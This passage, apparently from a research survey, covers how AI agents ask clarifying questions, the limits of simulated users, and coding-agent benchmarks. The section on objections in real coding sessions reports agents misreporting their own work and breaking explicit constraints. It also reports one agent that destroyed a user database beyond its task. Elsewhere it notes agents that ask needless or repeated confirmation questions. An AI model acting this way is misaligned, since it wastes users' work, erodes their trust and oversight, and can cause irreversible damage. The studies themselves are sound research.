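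A third risk is that the model learns to ask more often without learning when to ask. After training CollabLLM on code, Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of unambiguous ones, up from 10%. The rate roughly tripled in both groups, so training seems to have made the model more likely to ask in general.

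Users differ in the same way. Suppose an answer improves the result by 5 points, and a question takes away 1 point for half of users and 6 for the other half, who hate interruptions. A model that can't tell the two groups apart should ask everyone, for an average gain of 1.5 points, but one that can should ask only the first half, which raises the average gain to 2. PPP trains for such differences, but its preference score covers only conversations with at least one question, so an agent that correctly asks nothing of a user who wants no questions gets no credit in that score. The model that Bose and colleagues trained had a related fault. It asked very different users the same opening questions.

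### Training compared with methods at run time

Prompting is the easiest alternative to training, and a developer can change a prompt in minutes. In Wu's experiments, prompting achieved part of CollabLLM's improvement on every task. But the prompted model followed its instructions rigidly and asked unnecessary questions, and people took longer to finish with it than with CollabLLM or the same model without the prompt.

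REVOIR calculates the value of each question during the conversation, which in one test took about 14,200 more tokens per conversation than a prompted model used. Training does the extra computation before the model is put into use. PPP trains for 200 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, which implies roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. If each reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, they would use as many tokens as REVOIR's extra calculations in about 230,000 conversations. This comparison is very rough, since it ignores model size and the computation needed to update the models. Still, a company with millions of users would quickly save more tokens than the training used, while a small firm might never do so.

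An agent that calculates the value of information at run time adapts more easily to new conditions than a trained model does. If the laptop gets a bin from which deleted files can be recovered, the agent needs only the new payoffs to stop asking about old folders. A trained model will change its behaviour reliably only if its training included both situations or it generalises well from similar ones. In the cooking test, REVOIR also did better than a model fine-tuned for the task.

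Developers can combine training with an explicit method for deciding when to ask, as REVOIR uses. Zhang's results suggest that training improves the content of questions more than the decision of when to ask them. PROUR already combines the two, with a trained question writer and a separate rule for when to use it. But training may help less as models improve. PROUR's trained question writer added little when the agent was stronger, and none of the training experiments described here used a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

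## Simulated users and how well they stand in for people

Most of the training and testing described so far used a language model in place of the user, because it takes more conversations than researchers could hold with people. A test with a simulated user has four parts:

- **A hidden intent θ**, which the researchers write into the simulated user's instructions. On the laptop, the owner might need 12 gigabytes tonight, still use old-projects and not care about her downloads.
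- **Rules for revealing it.** She might open with "Free up some space", mention the deadline only if the agent asks, and never bring up the folder herself.
- **An agent with tools**, which can send messages, look things up and act.
- **A scorer**, which is either a program that compares the result with θ or another language model.

The rules for revealing θ largely determine what the test measures. If the owner explains everything in her first message, the test measures how well the agent carries out a task. If she reveals only what the agent asks about, it also measures how well the agent asks.

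### A trip in UserBench

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel planning. A user wants some combination of flight, hotel, apartment, rental car and restaurant, and gives only basic details and a limited budget. She also has several hidden preferences about each item. The researchers wrote 82 such preferences and 902 indirect ways to express them. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say her schedule is packed. The agent can find 18 options for each item. Three satisfy every preference, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours.

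GPT-4o plays the user. If the agent asks about a specific preference she has, she hints at it. If she has no such preference, she says so, and if the question is too general, she asks for a more specific one. After three turns without a useful question, she hints at a preference anyway. One episode with Claude Sonnet 4 went like this:

1. The user needed a flight from Los Angeles to New York, a rental car and a restaurant.
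2. The agent searched for all three, then asked four questions about the flight in one message. She answered only the first, saying she didn't mind a connection if she got to see another airport.
3. The agent asked about airlines, bags and amenities together. She replied that this was too vague.
4. It asked only about bags, and she had no preference.
5. It asked only about airlines, and she said she always felt well taken care of with United.
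6. It asked whether she would pay more for a shorter journey. She would, because long layovers made her restless.
7. The agent chose the best flight, having found three of her four preferences about it.

The question about airlines was also clear in step 3, and a real traveller would probably have answered it then. An agent that asks one thing at a time does better here partly because the simulated user handles lists of questions badly.

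The cheapest option that satisfies all the preferences scores 1, the other two suitable options score 0.8, and the rest score 0. In the main test, the agent chooses one option per item. In an easier version, it can choose several, and only the best one counts. The table shows the average scores and the share of preferences that agents found by asking.

| Model | Score, one choice | Found by asking (%) | Score, several choices | Found by asking (%) |
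|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 24.1 | 0.710 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 23.9 | 0.673 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 26.3 | 0.612 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 18.9 | 0.391 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.198 | 13.1 | 0.372 | 16.7 |

When allowed several choices, GPT-4o more than doubled its score while finding about half as many preferences, so it gained by guessing more often. With only one choice, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored about the same as an agent would by ignoring the user and picking at random from the 13 relevant options (an average of (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 13 = 0.2). Allowing more turns didn't reliably help. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are only an early baseline for the agents of late 2026.

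### Customers in τ-bench and τ²-bench

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customer has detailed instructions. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, she would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent can search and change the shop's records but must follow the shop's policies. A program then checks whether the records are correct and whether the agent gave her the information she wanted.

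This customer knows what she wants and usually says it plainly, so the test mainly measures whether the agent follows rules and makes the right changes. τ²-bench, its 2025 successor, gives the customer tools too, so the agent sometimes has to guide her through a step that it can't take itself. An agent could do well on both benchmarks and still be poor at discovering a user's tastes, which UserBench measures.

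### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play τ-bench's customers, who are normally simulated. The people covered 165 shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The researchers compared users' style, how much information they gave and when, how they handled uncertainty and clarification, and how they reacted to errors. The table gives some of the figures for people and for GPT-4o acting as the user.

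| Share of the user's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

When the agent asked one person for her name and postcode, she typed only those. GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns instead of her eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, but GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to that booking.

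For each measure, the researchers calculated the similarity between a model's figure M and the human figure H:

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite phrases, GPT-4o's similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. An overall index averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with two others. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0.

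These measures are crude because they count words and phrases, so "instead" can count as a reaction to an error when nothing has gone wrong. The participants were also playing a role, with no order or flight of their own at stake.

### Judging success and quality

Some tests also use the simulated user to rate the agent. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower.

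People also judged the conversations differently from τ-bench's program. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't capture what users care about. They have a good case on quality, since people rated conversations almost the same whether the program passed or failed them. But a customer can't see the shop's records, so if the agent exchanges her lamp for the wrong model and tells her that everything is done, she may leave satisfied even though the program is right to fail the agent.

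### Which way simulated users bias scores

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, probably because they gave information early and stayed patient. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the customer's instructions.

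*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The researchers had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, compared with 45.2% with the American participants. But with the Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts.

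Part of this pattern may be chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed every time by chance. The average also combines groups with different success rates, such as 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

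An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of a few points between two papers' results therefore means little if the papers used different simulators.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people. Users alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of their instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would put too little work into helping users avoid or correct their own mistakes.

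### Whether the ranking of agents changes

Simulated users can distort the ranking of agents as well as their scores, because they can favour one way of working. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B guesses. When users provide every detail, A completes 80% of tasks and B 85%. When they leave some out, A completes 70% and B 55%. A simulator that always provides every detail would rank B higher. But if real users leave details out half the time, A completes more tasks overall, 75% compared with 70%.

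The two τ-bench studies can't show whether this happens, because the people in each worked with only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared nine agents in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games, and had six simulators imitate those users in new sessions. A language model labelled the simulated users' reactions, such as accepting or correcting the work, and the researchers ranked the agents by satisfaction. They compared each ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, labelled the same way.

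The simulator from SimulatorArena, an earlier benchmark, agreed best with the real ranking of the nine agents. Its rank correlation was 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the right order. The researchers' own simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 18 right on average. The choice of simulator therefore affects how agents rank as well as how high they score.

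The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the simulators. The first column combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them.

| Simulator | Agreement on agents | Similarity to users as a group | Faithfulness to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Researchers' own, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Researchers' own, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
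| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulators that most resembled people were not the best at comparing agents. One reason may be that simulated users approve too easily. In one case, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images, and another only wrote prompts for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results perfect.

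The real ranking is also imperfect, because a language model judged how satisfied people were and agents with nearly equal scores could swap places by chance. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that simulated users can't reliably rank agents that perform similarly.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the methods that researchers use to check simulators. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing the goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six, and none detected a user who favoured one agent. The team's own set detected all ten, but the team had designed both the faults and the measures. Its best measure was also poor at telling individual faulty conversations from normal simulated ones, scoring 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

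Some findings from simulation have held up with people, including the fairly large advantages of AssistanceZero and CollabLLM. Laban's results on multi-turn conversations, the harm from asking questions in *PrefDisco*, and CAPE's gains have not been checked with people. CoShop's human study checked its model of shoppers but not its results for agents.

### Why researchers still simulate users

Simulated users make experiments as large as Laban's affordable. They also let researchers repeat a task many times to measure how reliable an agent is. A person can't do the same task ten times as if it were new, because she remembers the earlier attempts.

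Knowing the hidden intent is an even bigger advantage. With a real user, researchers have to ask what she wanted, and she may have forgotten, changed her mind or formed a view only when they asked. With a simulated user, they can compare the result with the θ they wrote. But they shouldn't judge the result by the simulated user's approval. In one session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe, the user's profile required an 8K image, but the simulated user accepted one with about a sixteenth as many pixels.

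### Making simulated users more realistic

One fix is to train simulators on real conversations between people and assistants. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators trained this way, called User Language Models. Assistants score substantially lower with them than with the usual simulators, but this doesn't prove that they are realistic, because a confused user also lowers the assistant's score. In the τ-bench comparison, one of these models, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 on the overall index. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

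Other researchers try to imitate individual users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a language model to judge which of two simulations is more faithful to a particular person. The judge agreed with the researchers on 88% of pairs, excluding pairs it scored equally. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell a simulated conversation from a human one about the same task. Such tests can show that a simulator sounds right, but it also has to react differently to good and bad work.

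Prompting for more varied users has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerians. A benchmark could include several kinds of user and report results for each. Some of these users should be inattentive, because many failures with real people began with the user's own mistakes.

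The most practical way to check simulated results is to run a small test with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 80 conversations with each agent to confirm a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, but about 1,500 to confirm one between 60% and 65%. A small test can therefore confirm a large improvement but not the order of two similar agents, which is where simulated users are most likely to be wrong.

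## How coding agents handle incomplete requests

Programming offers better evidence than most fields on how agents handle missing information. Researchers can check an agent's work with software tests instead of relying on a simulated user's approval. Many developers also publish complete records of their sessions with coding agents, which show what real users objected to.

### Bug reports with missing details

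*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from Python projects. Each report comes with tests that a correct fix must pass, and human reviewers had confirmed that it contained enough information. GPT-4o shortened the reports, mostly by removing code and error messages. Six models then tried to fix the bugs with the full reports, with the short ones, and with the short ones plus answers from a simulated user. In the last condition, the models had to ask questions, and GPT-4o played the user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changes.

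Every model fixed significantly more bugs when it asked questions than with the short report alone, but significantly fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate what the questions achieved, because the models could fix some bugs without asking. For example, a model that fixes 50% of bugs with full reports, 30% with short ones and 40% after asking questions has reached 80% of its full-report performance, but has recovered only half of the 20 percentage points it lost with the short reports.

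In a second experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. Half the reports were complete, and the prompt encouraged questions to varying degrees. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Short reports, mild prompt (%) | Full reports, mild prompt (%) | Short reports, strong prompt (%) | Full reports, strong prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
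| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models were good at telling complete reports from shortened ones, and Sonnet 3.5 did best when the prompt moderately encouraged it to ask questions. Llama asked about both kinds equally often. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when it had a choice, although it got more information than any other model when it had to ask. The missing information should have been easy to notice, since the shortened reports contain less technical detail than real incomplete reports. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

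The Claude Sonnet models asked about four questions per bug, and Qwen asked six. The Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen often asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. It fixed 52% of the bugs when the user had told it the file locations and 55% when the user hadn't. The answers don't seem to have helped much, but these were different bugs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the answers did harm.

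### Which details matter most

An agent that can ask only a few questions should start with the missing details that affect the result most. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted these details into six kinds: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the bug, software versions and external references. They had GPT-5 write shortened reports that left out different combinations of these details, and tested a coding agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open model, on 700 of them. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with full reports to 23.7% with shortened ones.

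The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to estimate how much each kind of detail helps. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with no details, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behaviour, and 45% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points on its own and 15 if the agent already has the expected behaviour, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. The expected behaviour adds 10 points on its own and 5 if the agent already has the error message, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full gain of 25 points.

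The researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from which of six kinds of detail were present, then used its predictions to calculate a value for each kind. Error information had the highest value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had a value of 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

The paper gives conflicting figures for which details people leave out most often. Its table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of incomplete reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but its discussion reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is also the detail that helps the agent most. That would contradict the paper's claim that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most.

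To be useful, a question must also be one the user can answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the short one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be requests for something concrete, such as an error log, a version number, a ten-line example or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were about details such as the order in which internal components run. When models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and success levelled off.

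The researchers then trained CLARITI, a question writer with 8 billion parameters. Its reward is the average of four scores, which depend on whether the questions:

- ask for information that is not already in the report
- are specific to the bug and don't repeat one another
- are answerable
- cover the kinds of detail with high Shapley values

CLARITI gets no reward for questions that fail an early check, such as those that repeat what the user has said, even if they are easy to answer.

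In a test on 250 bugs, the coding agent solved 41.6% when given full bug reports. With incomplete reports, it solved 22.4% without clarifying questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI. CLARITI's questions led to only three more solved bugs than GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

When the researchers removed the answerability score from training, the success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Their other results make this doubtful, because GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than this weakened version's, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the bugs with them. Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only about 37% of the time. Real users might also know more or less than their written reports contain.

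### Building software for a client

An agent working from a bug report can examine the existing code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on new software, where many more decisions depend on the client. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions before it starts coding. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a second copy of the model checks each reply against the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every test.

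GPT-6 Astra passed the most of the 100 tasks (67), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63), Claude Fable 5.1 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (57), Qwen-3.8 Max (55), GLM-5.3 (54), Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna (49 each), and GLM-5.3 Flash (39). The margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

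For two of the models, the researchers also measured success when the model asked no questions and when it had the full requirements. The table compares these results with those for bug reports. The last column gives the share of the lost performance that questions recovered.

| Test | No questions (%) | With questions (%) | Everything stated (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, GPT-5 nano asks | 22.4 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 38 |
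| Bug reports, GPT-5 asks | 22.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 69 |
| Bug reports, CLARITI asks | 22.4 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 75 |
| New software, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 62 |
| New software, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 52 |

The very low scores without questions probably make guessing look worse than it would be for a real client. The tests require particular inputs, outputs and ways to start the program, and some of these details are available only from the client. A real client might accept several designs. The prompts also include instructions to ask about such details, so the scores don't show whether agents would have asked without them.

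Li and colleagues also tested whether agents understood the client's answers. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered 512 questions about the requirements, so the test did not affect the copy that wrote the software. Agents that answered more accurately also tended to build more working software. But depending on the model, they answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In another 6.1% to 7.8% of all cases, they described a requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the test for it. Asking the client better questions would not have prevented either kind of mistake.

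### Objections in 20,574 real sessions

Experiments like these can't show how often missing details cause trouble in ordinary work, because the researchers choose what to leave out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines real work, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used an agent inside a code editor in 12,231 of these sessions and from the command line in the other 8,343.

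The researchers searched for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 read each whole session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. It needed the whole session because an objection in the eighth message may depend on an instruction in the third. It then rechecked the list and rejected every claim that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of the 29,896 candidates. In many of the rejected cases, GPT-5.4 had flagged the agent's behaviour as a problem but the developer hadn't complained.

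Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 full sessions to see what the search had missed, and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong in each episode, why, and how it ended. On a sample of 100 episodes, it matched the experts' labels 84% of the time for the type of problem, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

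The table gives the percentage of episodes with each type of problem. An episode can have more than one.

| Problem | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
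| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

Agents often misread a request by choosing a plausible but wrong interpretation. One developer asked for pagination on a web page, and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. In another session, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Agents typically broke constraints in simpler ways, such as repeatedly asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or turning a small database change into a full migration.

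The most common cause, in 36.49% of episodes, was a failure to follow a clear instruction. Underspecified instructions caused 15.36%. In 26.85%, the cause wasn't clear from the conversation.

Most of the damage was minor. In 90.50% of episodes the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and in another 8.44% it did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but such cases, like the reported file deletions, are serious even though they are rare. In one, an agent that was supposed to set up passwordless login replaced the existing user database and destroyed the accounts in it.

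### What objections cannot show

Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer corrected it. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents depend heavily on developers' oversight. But they counted an episode only if the developer objected, which leaves out most of the mistakes that agents caught by themselves. The 91.49% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents need correction.

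The records also leave out developers who fixed a mistake without comment, gave up on the agent or never noticed that anything was wrong. Omitting the first group probably makes the count of faulty code too low, since fixing a small bug in an editor can be quicker than describing it to the agent. Broken constraints are easier to count because the developer can point to the rule that was broken.

These records also omit successful guesses, because a developer who likes how an agent filled a gap in her request has nothing to object to. We therefore can't use the records to calculate how often guesses are right, which an agent would need to know to work out the value of information. The records also don't show whether a question would have prevented a given mistake.

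Even the line between stated and unstated wishes is unclear. The researchers classified the destruction of user accounts as a broken constraint, although they write that the agent should have inferred this constraint once the data loss became visible. Some of the 38.33% therefore involves unstated limits that people expect any agent to respect.

### Interruptions and discarded code

About a quarter of Tang's sessions came from an early version of a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers had chosen to publish their logs. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

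The 45.7% includes messages in which developers changed their requirements or added information they had left out, so it is not a rate of agent failure. A model sorted the messages, and its labels matched human labels on only 79% of a test sample. Tang and colleagues used a stricter method and found about five episodes per 100 developer messages on the command line. One episode can include several objections, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

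Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into the versions that developers saved to their projects, up from 44.3% in the collection's April release. Agents may have improved, but the collection also tripled in size and came to include more projects and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the saved code, 65.0% of their lines survived, perhaps because those developers checked less carefully.

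Discarded code is only a rough measure of misread intent. A developer may ask for two versions and keep one, or delete a test script after using it. The figure also makes agents look more efficient than they are, because the logging tool records a session only when the developer saves some code. It therefore leaves out sessions in which developers discarded all of the agent's work.

### When Claude Code asks

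Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the same product. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but the rate of interruptions rose more slowly. Overall, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons for each.

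| Why Claude Code stopped | Share (%) | Why users interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To get passwords or other access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
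| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. In others, the agent offered a choice between approaches, which can also reveal a preference the user hasn't stated, so up to about half of the stops may have concerned hidden intent. Another third were requests for test results or access, which have little to do with what the user wants.

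New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely more on correcting the agent than on approving its actions in advance, which makes sense for code because developers can test it and restore an earlier version.

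In *SWE-chat*, by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them questions. The two studies probably count different things. *SWE-chat* appears to count only questions the agent sent through a special question tool, while Anthropic had Claude judge why the agent stopped. The developers in *SWE-chat* are also a small group of early adopters who work on public code.

Anthropic has far more data than *SWE-chat*, whose transcripts anyone can read. But Anthropic is studying its own product, used its own model to classify the sessions, and can't release them for outsiders to check. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment. Claude asks more questions on hard tasks, which is a good sign but doesn't show that the answers improved the work.

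### Unstated wishes and ignored instructions

Missing information clearly hurts agents' performance. Without asking questions, agents solved about half as many bugs from the shortened reports and almost none of the client tasks. But missing information caused only some of the failures, even in tests built around it. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 of the client tasks after asking questions and 25 when given the full requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 61 and 29. So roughly half of each model's failures would probably have remained if the client had stated everything at the start. The simulated clients in these tests always answered patiently and accurately, so real clients might leave more gaps.

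In the records of real work, ignored instructions seem to be a bigger problem than unstated wishes. Among episodes with a clear cause, about half involved failing to follow a clear instruction and about a fifth involved underspecified instructions. The episodes with no clear cause are unlikely to reverse this, because they are most common where agents wrote faulty code or misreported their work, not where they misread a request. The true share of unstated wishes is probably somewhat higher than a fifth, since broken rules are easier to complain about and some of those rules were never stated.

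Training agents to ask better questions would therefore address only a minority of the recorded complaints. A developer who has already said "don't ask for confirmation" gains nothing from another question. In such cases, the agent needs to track the instructions it has and check its actions against them, as ProvenanceGuard partly does. Tack and colleagues saw a similar problem in models they had told the correct intent.

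This need may be growing. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but a rising share of episodes involved broken constraints, both in code editors and on the command line. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at following rules. Developers may also have started giving them more rules.
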